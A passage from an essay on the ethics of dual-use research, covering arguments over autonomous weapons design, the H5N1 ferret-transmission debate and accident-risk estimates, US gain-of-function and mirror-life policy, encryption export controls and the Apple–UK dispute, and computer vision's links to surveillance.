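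Galliott concludes from the designers' responsibility that they should stay and make the weapons safer. He thinks people with more skill and money have a greater obligation to act when problems arise. Designers might program an autonomous weapon to abort a strike when it detects the Red Cross symbol, or to keep away from schools and hospitals. If responsible manufacturers withdraw, less reputable ones may do the work. A ban can also do harm. Galliott's example is the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on tear gas in warfare, which may leave soldiers having to shoot people they could have driven away.

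Forge's point about guided bombs applies to some of these proposals. If software can recognise a Red Cross symbol in order to avoid it, a programmer needs to change very little to make a weapon target it. Governments with safer weapons may also use force more often. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year, each killing ten civilians. A new weapon that kills four per strike will save 600 lives a year if the number of strikes stays the same. If the number rises to 250, the new weapon saves nobody, and at 300 strikes 200 more civilians die than before. Galliott counts a greater willingness to intervene as an advantage, because fear of casualties often keeps states from intervening in humanitarian crises, but the same fear may also keep them out of unjust wars.

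Other proposals are harder for Forge to dismiss, such as the guns Galliott mentions that will not fire for an unauthorised user. This lock could save a police officer if a thief grabs her pistol, and it gives a murderer very little he did not have before. Yet Forge opposes research that improves weapons as well as research that invents them, so his ban seems to cover the lock too, which is hard to accept.

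Galliott has a much weaker argument from the needs of the state. He says that we need people to be tools of the state, and that it may be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned and requires of him. He adds that if the public does not support the technology or the war, the politicians are responsible, not the designer. On this view, Haber and almost everyone else who designed weapons for a government would be blameless.

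### The country facing invasion

Forge tells Galliott that if everyone agreed to a ban on AI weapons, there would be none, and that this would be a good thing. But conscientious designers would comply first, and an aggressor's designers might never comply. Forge uses the example of the T-34 tank, which he thinks Soviet factories were right to build during the war. They could build it only because someone had already designed it. If Soviet engineers had followed Forge's advice against weapons research while German engineers ignored it, the Red Army would have fought with older and worse tanks.

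In his 2007 article, Forge considered a less sympathetic country. A powerful nuclear-armed state has branded J's country a rogue, and J wonders whether to help build a nuclear deterrent. Her work might prevent an invasion or a nuclear attack. It might also keep her rulers in power until they attack their neighbours with the weapons she helped to develop. Forge is right that a country under threat is not always innocent and may not stay so. But J's case differs from that of a Soviet tank designer facing Hitler, and it is reasonable to give the two different advice.

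*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) belongs to this more flexible tradition. It examines when a state may risk the harm that new military technology can do, and argues that states must at least consider the problem, even if they decide that the moral objections to a particular technology outweigh its benefits.

### Failing to prevent harm

Forge has the same answer for Galliott and the threatened country. A designer may be accountable for what people do with her weapon, but Forge says she is not accountable for the consequences of refusing to make it. In his moral system, failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy.

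This is too strong. A man who lets a toddler drown in a paddling pool to keep his sleeves dry has only failed to prevent a harm, yet nearly everyone would blame him. Forge could retreat to the more popular view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but that would not support a total ban. Suppose unjust uses of a design would kill an expected 1,000 people, and that causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one. The designer should then refuse if the weapon would save 2,000 people, but not if it would save 10,000. A larger multiple only raises the number of lives the weapon has to save. To make refusal blameless in every case, Forge has to give no weight to the people the designer could have saved.

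The claim also affects how much a designer's ignorance matters. If refusing can never be blameworthy, a designer who is unsure about the future can always avoid blame by refusing. If refusing can be blameworthy, her ignorance is a problem whichever she chooses, because she also doesn't know how many people will die without the weapon. Forge requires a designer to have good reasons for going ahead but not for stopping. Yet he accepts that preventing harm can justify killing, even when the killing prevents no more harm than it causes. It would be strange if saving lives could matter enough to justify killing but never enough to make it wrong to refuse to design a weapon.

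A better reason to distrust designers who say their weapon will save lives is that they often have jobs and careers at stake, and their governments often exaggerate threats, as the American government did with a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. A scientist who knows this might sensibly refuse to design a weapon unless the evidence that it will save lives is very strong. That rule would have kept many people out of weapons laboratories, and it might have kept Kalashnikov out of his, since the German invasion was over when he finished the rifle. It would still have allowed work on a tank to stop Hitler. Forge's argument therefore supports a strong presumption against designing weapons, but not a ban without exceptions.

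### What follows for algorithms

Algorithms are even easier to copy than rifles, because a factory needs steel, machine tools and trained workers to make an AK-47, while anyone can copy a program in seconds. Forge's argument depends on primary purpose as well as on how designs spread. Otherwise it would condemn nearly all research in computer science. A program that chooses which people an autonomous weapon will shoot is part of a weapon, but a method for finding the shortest route through a network is not, even though both ambulance drivers and artillery convoys can use it. Forge's argument would apply to an engineer who later adapts the method to guide missiles, but not to the mathematician who discovered it.

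*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) defends the broader view that people are responsible for uses they could reasonably foresee. AI developers know that people can put their systems to almost any use, so even civilian developers bear some responsibility when people use their systems in armed conflict. This is plausible, but it does not follow that developers should stop building these systems.

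An argument for banning general-purpose research would have to combine foreseeable use with Forge's demand for good reason to expect only justified uses. Trucks would fail that test. Terrorists have driven trucks into crowds often enough that any manufacturer can foresee another attack, and no manufacturer can rule one out. Most software would fail too. In *Designers, Morality and the AK-47*, Berkun points out that people can use even a spreadsheet or a calendar to plan violence, and he concludes that the user's intention trumps the designer's. His point is a good reason not to condemn everything a killer might find useful, but it does not excuse someone who designs a rifle.

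A critic of general-purpose research could exempt trucks by returning to primary purpose as the test, but that would exempt most algorithms too. She could instead count the good that trucks do, but then she would also have to count the good that algorithms do. This is the weak form of the argument, which judges each project by its likely uses, as Douglas recommends, instead of condemning them all at once.

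## Bird flu experiments and the weighing of harm against benefit

Douglas invented the numbers for his airborne flu virus, but by the time he wrote, two groups of virologists had made a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists have argued ever since about whether the benefits of such work justify the danger. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts the weak form of the dual-use argument, but they disagree about how large the harms and benefits are.

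### The two H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, gives a death rate of 59 per cent among recorded human cases. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had made the virus contagious between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different kind of experiment. The US government had funded both groups.

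The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, asked the researchers to leave key details out of their papers. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the board feared the details would help someone build a weapon. In 2012 the researchers submitted revised versions, the board changed its mind, and *Science* and *Nature* published the papers.

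Supporters of the experiments mainly hoped for early warning. If scientists knew which genetic changes let H5N1 spread between mammals, they could look for those changes in samples from birds and patients. Some also expected better drugs and vaccines. The danger might also have arisen without the experiments. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though no single strain had them all. Censorship also had a downside, because the World Health Organization's plans for a flu pandemic depend on countries sharing information.

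Critics feared that the virus might be used in an attack or escape, and doubted the benefits of the experiments. Evans points out that a pandemic virus might arise with different mutations, and that the same mutation can have opposite effects in different strains. Even a correct warning would achieve little if factories could not make enough vaccine in time.

The board's first recommendation resembles the restricted sharing that Douglas favours, but here it would have had serious drawbacks. The details that worried the board included the specific genetic changes, which laboratories checking wild viruses need to know. Unlike Douglas's vaccine project, a warning system for bird flu depends on people in many countries, any of whom might pass the details on.

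Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a stricter test before an experiment begins. They take it from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of research on human subjects. Research that risks human life must offer benefits that make up for the risk, and there must be no safer way to get those benefits. The second requirement can greatly reduce the benefit that counts in an experiment's favour. If an experiment would save an expected 2,500 lives, but the same money spent on safer research would save 2,000, only the additional 500 lives count.

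### Two estimates of the risk of an accident

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger. They started from American records for 2004 to 2010, which contained 4 infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, a laboratory-year being one laboratory working for one year. They assumed a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak:

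4/2,044 × (0.05 to 0.6) ≈ 0.0001 to 0.001 per laboratory-year

On these figures, one laboratory would cause a pandemic about once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. The estimated death toll of such a pandemic is between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell that puts the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Both figures use the higher probability. With the lower probability, the lower figure would be 200 deaths, which is still a lot for one laboratory's yearly benefits to outweigh.

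Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), objected that the estimate ignored the precautions in his laboratory. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. Ten people had access to his laboratory. He then reduced the risk in several steps:

- a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, training and other safety measures
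- 65 per cent for vaccination
- 80 per cent for prompt antiviral drugs
- a factor of 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus
- another factor of 100 because the hospital would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed
- a factor of 2 because the virus spread less easily than pandemic flu

With the highest figure for onward spread, 60 per cent, his calculation becomes:

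10 × (1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year

That is one escape in about 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

The highest estimates on the two sides differ by a factor of about 40 million. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000 of that difference. Fouchier acknowledges that nobody has exact figures for how well each safety measure works, though he considers his guesses conservative.

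Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, call the factor of 10 arbitrary and make the same complaint about quarantine. From clinical data, they estimate that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They add that many of the workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier counts some of the protection twice. The absence of viral infections from the records is also weaker evidence than he supposes. With no such infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

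Precautions inside a laboratory also do nothing once a virus has left it by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material believing it was harmless. In one of them, a sample of a milder flu virus also contained H5N1.

Very small probabilities are also hard to trust because the calculation itself may be wrong. Nobody could be sure enough of the six reductions in Fouchier's calculation to believe his final figure. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that his model is badly mistaken and that the true risk is 0.0001 a year, the bottom of his critics' range. That possibility alone adds a risk of 0.0000001 a year, more than 3,000 times his whole estimate.

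Fouchier is right that laboratories differ, and his critics agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for better safety measures. Their estimate depends on only four infections, none with flu, but it is still more useful than his because its main inputs come from real accidents. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that in 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If all of them continued for ten years at the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between about 1.4 and 13 per cent.

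### A safer virus is also a less useful one

Another reason Fouchier thought the danger was small was that his virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people, so it would probably spread less well among humans. Adapting a virus to one animal often makes it milder in others, and some vaccines come from viruses weakened this way.

Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that this argument weakens the case for the research. The experiments were supposed to reveal which wild viruses might spread among people. Suppose one in four of the viruses they produce is dangerous to humans and the rest are mild. The risk from the laboratory then falls to a quarter of the original estimate. But a health agency that relied on the results would be wrong three times out of four when it identified a wild virus as a threat, and might send its teams to the wrong place.

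The CDC used mutations identified in ferret experiments as warning signs, and it sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of these mutations there. Nobody knows whether this improved its decisions. The flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, which killed at least 100,000 people, lacked a mutation that the CDC treats as an important warning sign.

This is a good objection, and it applies to other comparisons of harm and benefit. The same fact often affects both sides of the inequality, so a maker who assumes that her discovery works well when she lists its benefits has to assume the same when she lists its dangers.

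### Why misuse is harder to estimate

Both calculations cover only accidents. They leave out the chance that someone would copy or steal the virus and release it on purpose, although Lipsitch and Inglesby say a full risk assessment must allow for theft. An accident differs from misuse because the laboratory itself causes the harm. If the risk of an accident is high enough, the experiments are wrong even if no one ever misuses the results. The estimates are also little help in deciding whether to publish, which was the question before the board in 2011, because the virus could still escape from the laboratory if the results went unpublished.

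Inglesby and Relman (2016) complain in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately* that the debate paid little attention to misuse. One reason is that laboratories record accidents, while people planning an attack hide their work. Unlike equipment failures such as a leaking glove, attackers also adapt to precautions.

Estimating how much harm a publication adds requires knowing who wants to cause a pandemic, what they already know and what else they lack. A state weapons programme may have experts who could work out the method themselves, so the paper would help it little. A group without skilled staff or a laboratory could not use the paper at all. Publication makes the most difference to people who have nearly everything they need except the information, and nobody knows how many of them there are. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten,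 the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Past attacks are little help in estimating the risk of misuse. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The attack showed that some people are willing to use a pathogen as a weapon, but anthrax does not spread from person to person as flu does, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such attacks occur.

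The consultancy Gryphon Scientific nevertheless attempted an estimate for the US government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the chance of an accidental pandemic from this kind of research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious. The paper therefore doubles the risk to include misuse. It assumes that a quarter of the research is American, so it multiplies by four to get a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. The doubling is better than leaving misuse out, which would treat its probability as zero. But it rests on judgement, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

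### Evans on who gains and who loses

Evans thinks that multiplying likelihood by magnitude leaves out the social side of dual use, including what he calls positional value. Some goods are worth having only if somebody else lacks something. Security is one of them, because people are safe from an attacker only if the attacker cannot carry out his plans. If two hostile countries learn the same new method, adding up their new capabilities would miss the fact that neither may be any safer from the other.

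Evans also argues that the benefits are relational, meaning that they depend on many people besides the scientists. Before a paper on flu can protect anyone, companies have to develop and make a vaccine, regulators have to check it, and doctors have to give it to people who are willing to take it. A terrorist, by contrast, can take what he needs from published science without anybody's cooperation.

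Suppose a paper has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine design, factories have a 40 per cent chance of making enough in time, and the vaccine has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the country where the outbreak starts. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. Someone who considered only the science would have put the chance of benefit at 50 per cent. Evans worries in particular about the last step, because pandemic strains are most likely to arise in developing countries, which may not get the vaccine. Their people would then bear much of the risk while others got the benefit.

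A defender of the inequality can reply that these objections are no reason to stop multiplying. The 5 per cent came from multiplication, and a careful calculation would also include the effect of one side's gains on the other's safety. Evans accepts that someone with enough information could do the calculation, but doubts that anybody will do it well, since people overvalue whatever is close to them, including a scientist's own enjoyment of research. The point about unequal shares is harder to answer, because a total of expected lives does not depend on whose lives they are. Anyone who thinks it unfair to endanger one group to benefit another has to consider that separately.

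Evans's account also suggests other remedies. If a shortage of factories keeps vaccines from reaching people, governments can build more. They can also improve disease surveillance, or teach biosafety in schools as genetic engineering becomes easier for amateurs. These measures reduce the harm from natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, and they do not require anyone to guess terrorists' intentions.

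### The precautionary principle

When the numbers are this uncertain, some people would follow the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, instead of weighing harm against benefit. Steve Clarke, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, finds at least twenty versions of the principle and describes three kinds.

The mildest kind of precautionary principle only corrects how people weigh harms against benefits. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, tells governments not to put off protecting the environment just because they lack full scientific certainty about a threat. Another kind puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The strong kind replaces the weighing and ignores benefits, as does the strong form of the dual-use argument. A European conference on the seas declared in 1994 that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount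 of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

The objection to the strong kind is that it can forbid every option. Clarke's example is a country running short of energy. Nuclear power stations might have accidents, fossil fuels make climate change worse, and a shortage of power could cause unrest, so the principle rules out all three. Bird flu research presents the same difficulty. A laboratory virus might escape and kill millions. But if nobody does the research, a natural pandemic might kill millions whom the research would have saved. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both doing the research and not doing it.

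Defenders can limit the principle to risks above some threshold of likelihood or seriousness. Clarke doubts this helps, because a high threshold leaves out many of the risks they worry about and a low one brings the contradiction back. He thinks people overlook the contradiction because they look at one danger at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying. An estimated 350 more people than usual died on the roads in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

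The version about the burden of proof survives this objection, because it doesn't stop anyone from counting benefits. It would have made a difference in Fouchier's case. If the researcher has to show that his work is safe, a reduction by a factor of 100 counts for little until he has evidence for it. But he would have to answer only for the risks of doing the work, so someone else would need to argue that not doing it is dangerous.

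Clarke also warns that the word "dilemma" suggests a choice between doing the research and not doing it. Scientists can often choose among several projects with overlapping benefits and different risks, and should compare them all.

### American policy since 2025

The United States has moved from reviewing dangerous research towards banning it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous (Executive Order 14292). On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the government's 2024 rules on dual-use research.

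The policy lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The ban would almost certainly have covered the H5N1 experiments. A project that might fall under the ban goes to an independent review body, which can recommend funding if it concludes that the ban does not apply. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

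The policy opposes such research on the grounds that the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks. This is a weak-form judgement, although the statement that the research should not take place "in any circumstance" resembles the strong form. The policy makes the judgement once for a whole class of research instead of separately for each project. This approach has some merit, because a scientist who wants to do an experiment is badly placed to judge it.

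The drafters did not fully commit to it, however. In a footnote they add that some research will help to produce medical countermeasures, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. A scientist whose work might lead to a vaccine therefore cannot easily tell whether that benefit exempts the work from the ban or is irrelevant. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall is more hostile, and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

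Some evidence supports the worry about strictness. According to Huxiu, agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions last until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. An officer of the society would rather fund safer laboratories and better training. The society's warning is a practical example of Clarke's objection that stopping research also has risks.

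The policy also leaves gaps. It does not forbid privately funded experiments, though officials are to consider further rules for them. It bans designing new agents purely on a computer only if a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns is involved.

### Mirror life

The policy's ban includes mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium.

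In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The group thought that doing so was at least a decade away.

The case for stopping is much easier to make for mirror bacteria than it was for bird flu. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, so we would lose little by not making the organism. Flu researchers could say that a natural pandemic might kill people if they did nothing, but there are no natural mirror bacteria to prepare for. Even the strong precautionary principle is consistent here, since it forbids making the organism and has hardly any reason to forbid not making it.

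Stopping early also avoids some of the difficulties of 2011, when researchers had already made the virus and had papers awaiting publication at two journals. No laboratory is close enough to making a mirror cell to argue that a rival is about to finish one. Restraint could still fail if a single well-funded group disagreed, as the theory of the unilateralist's curse predicts. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against the work and that scientists are divided over a ban.

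They also have to decide how early to stop. One laboratory could make mirror proteins for medicine and another could learn to build ordinary cells from scratch. Neither might intend to make a mirror bacterium, but their combined results would bring one closer. The American policy forbids funding for the creation of mirror organisms but does not mention these earlier steps. Banning the earlier steps too would prevent useful medicines and much basic biology, while banning only the last step relies on everyone who could take it choosing not to.

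## Encryption and computer vision

In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and tried to stop its export. In 2020 Joseph Redmon, who had created one of the most popular programs for recognising objects in images, stopped doing computer vision research because of how other people were using such programs. Both technologies have a wide range of uses, and anyone can copy the software at almost no cost. The government accused the makers of encryption software of wrongdoing, which most of them denied, while Redmon came to object to his own work.

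### Encryption as a munition

In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which they keep secret. Only the private key can unscramble the message. Two strangers can therefore write to each other in secret without first meeting to agree on a password.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Diffie later testified in court that he had worried about privacy in a world where people would have close relationships with others they had never met, according to the American cryptographer Phillip Rogaway in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015).

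American law put strong encryption on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporting it required a licence. Exported products usually had short keys, often of 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the same computer would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. The rules were meant to leave foreigners with encryption that American spies could break, but in 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on a network of workstations.

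Officials worried, with some reason, about terrorists, drug dealers and child abusers as well as foreign governments. Police in Sacramento reportedly could not read a convicted paedophile's diary because he had encrypted it. But the controls covered only exports, and an American criminal could legally use any encryption he liked. At most, the controls made strong encryption less common at home, since a company that had to weaken its product for foreign customers had a reason to sell the weak version to everyone.

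Ordinary people needed strong encryption to shop online, send medical records and write to their lawyers. It also prevents crimes, such as the theft of card numbers, so fear of crime was a reason to spread it as well as to restrict it.

### Zimmermann and Bernstein

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which brought public-key encryption to home computers. He gave it away in 1991, when the Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to let the government read their customers' messages. Other people put PGP on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 customs investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could take overseas and scan into a computer. Prosecutors dropped the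 case in January 1996 without charging him, but other developers of privacy software have since faced criminal charges.

Zimmermann could foresee that some criminals would use PGP, since he couldn't control who downloaded it. He could reply that it added little to what they could do, because the mathematics was already public and a drug cartel could afford to hire a programmer. PGP mattered more to people without money or technical skill, most of whom were not criminals. Zimmermann told the Senate in 1996 that human rights groups were using it to protect witnesses. On balance this favours his decision to release PGP, though nobody has good numbers for the harm or the benefit.

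Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption program, so the government was restricting instructions for using a common tool that it already let people export freely.

Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech, which the American constitution protects. In 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. Even a final victory would have left open whether Bernstein ought to publish, because the case concerned only what the state may forbid.

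Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, blames the failure of the controls on how easily code spreads and on the growth of global online trade. He finds that bans tend to fail when a technology is in high demand, involves many parties, and can be developed in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. All of this was true of encryption. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because making one takes rare materials and large plants.

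### Apple and the British government

Governments have mostly given up trying to stop encryption from spreading, but some still want companies to keep a way of reading what their customers encrypt. The Clinton administration proposed something similar in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the keys with government agencies, and hardly anyone wanted one.

Britain is now in a similar dispute with Apple. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, explains that Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to customers' online storage only on their own devices, so Apple cannot open their accounts even if a court orders it to. The British government secretly gave Apple a "technical capability notice", a legal order to maintain its ability to read such accounts. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature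 from British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that the government later limited its demand to users in Britain and that Apple challenged this version too.

The government would not admit that the notice existed. In early 2025 it even wanted to keep Apple's legal claim secret, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the notice existed anyway. The legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) point out in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* that no British court had ever done this against the government's wishes, but they regret that the tribunal will hear crucial parts of the case in private. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The campaign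 groups Privacy International and Liberty are also challenging the government's power to issue such notices (Privacy International, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*).

The government would let Apple sell encryption as long as the company keeps a way in for the police, which is a precaution in the terms of the weak form. A government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world is no different.

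A warrant lets the police search one suspect's house, however, whereas Apple would have to keep a way into every customer's account before anyone suspected them of anything. A hacker or a foreign government might get in the same way. The precaution might therefore do significant harm, though not necessarily ruinous harm, since Apple still holds keys for customers who leave Advanced Data Protection off.

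It is also uncertain how many criminals the police would catch. In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned of such access. The officials may be right about careless criminals, some of whom do terrible things. But someone planning a terrorist attack has a strong reason to switch, and free encryption programs are easy to find.

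### Rogaway on power

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's communication American and British spies were collecting. Rogaway was dismayed that most of his fellow cryptographers thought the surveillance had nothing to do with them. In a 2015 lecture he told them that cryptography "rearranges power".

For Rogaway, politics is about who has how much power. A new technique changes what people can do to one another, so it has political effects even if its inventor only wanted to solve a puzzle. Rogaway says Rotblat's work on the bomb would have been political even if Rotblat had never campaigned against nuclear weapons.

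Whether encryption shifts power towards individuals or institutions depends on its design. Ordinary encryption tends to help ordinary people, because it needs no expensive equipment and is easy to share, and even a state cannot read a properly encrypted message without the key. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address serves as her public key, so her friends can write to her without looking up a key. But a central authority issues all the private keys, so it can read everybody's messages, and spies need to subvert only that one organisation to do the same. A paper on either kind may look like pure mathematics.

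Rogaway quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says that encryption is just mathematics and "math has no agency". Rogaway accepts that the same mathematics can serve different interests. For example, a film company can use encryption to lock a film on a customer's own machine, which gives the company more control and the customer less. But Rogaway denies that all uses are equally likely.

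Rogaway had a similar disagreement with Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, which adds random errors to the answers a database gives so that users cannot learn much about any one person in it. Rogaway complains that the technique treats the database's owner as the good guy, although the owner is often the main threat. Mironov replied that the definition leaves open who holds the data, and that in some versions each person keeps their own. Rogaway thinks that cost, habit and the authorities' wish to hold the data will nearly always lead to a central database.

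Mironov is right about the definition, but that does not refute Rogaway's prediction about what organisations will do with it. Rogaway's claim that technical work is political is therefore most convincing where there is evidence about likely users, and much weaker for a theorem that might help anybody or nobody. Even if the neutrality thesis is false, the work may not be wrong, because some shifts in power are good. Rogaway wants cryptographers to do more work on tools that resist mass surveillance.

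*On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, raises a milder doubt. Cryptographers may have done good research that nobody used, or the failure may have been in computer security more generally. The blogger mostly agrees with Rogaway in the end. But if companies ignored good tools, cryptographers bear less of the blame for mass surveillance than Rogaway suggests.

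### What an object detector does

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and adds a label, such as "person" or "dog", with a score for how likely the label is to be right. Redmon's detector is called YOLO, for "you only look once", because it processes the whole picture in a single pass.

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third version of YOLO. The program lays three grids over the picture, from coarse to fine, and predicts three boxes for every cell. Each box comes with 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for whether it contains an object, and 80 for the kinds of object it might contain. A small picture of 320 by 320 pixels produces 6,300 boxes, and the program discards nearly all of them. Processing a picture of this size took 22 milliseconds. That is about 45 pictures a second, which is fast enough for live video.

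A person is only one of the 80 kinds of object, along with zebras and trucks. The same program can help a car avoid a cyclist, count animals in a national park or follow people through a shopping centre.

Much of the paper is a joke, including its references, but the ending is serious. Redmon and Farhadi ask what people will do with detectors. Many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook, and the two pretend to be surprised that these companies might use the technology to harvest personal information. The military is the other big funder, and according to a footnote, the US Office of Naval Research and Google had paid for the author's work. Redmon and Farhadi hope that most people use the technology to count zebras or track their cats, but they think researchers must at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it.

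Two years later, in an online discussion about whether social harm should ever stop someone from submitting a paper, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He added that for most of graduate school he had believed the myth that science is apolitical.

### From papers to patents

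Redmon was judging from what he had seen. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how far vision research contributes to surveillance. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading venue, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, dating from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers.

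404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which reports on an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and recorded what kinds of data each one extracted. They then used a program to search the rest for words associated with surveillance.

In the study's sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. An earlier version of the study found that 68 per cent involved human bodies or body parts, and that only 1 per cent dealt only with things other than people. From the 1990s to the 2010s, the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold.

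A sample of 100 is small, but the true share of papers is very likely between 83 and 94 per cent. It is harder to say how much of this work is harmful, because data about people can include medical scans and images of pedestrians whom a driverless car has to avoid. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, points out that police have asked for video from driverless cars, so a safety system can end up being used for surveillance. That risk is real, but it does not make pedestrian detection mainly a surveillance technology.

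The links to patents also need caution, because many patents never become products and an inventor may cite a paper without depending on it. The conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so a fivefold rise in the number of linked papers does not by itself mean that a larger share of the field served surveillance.

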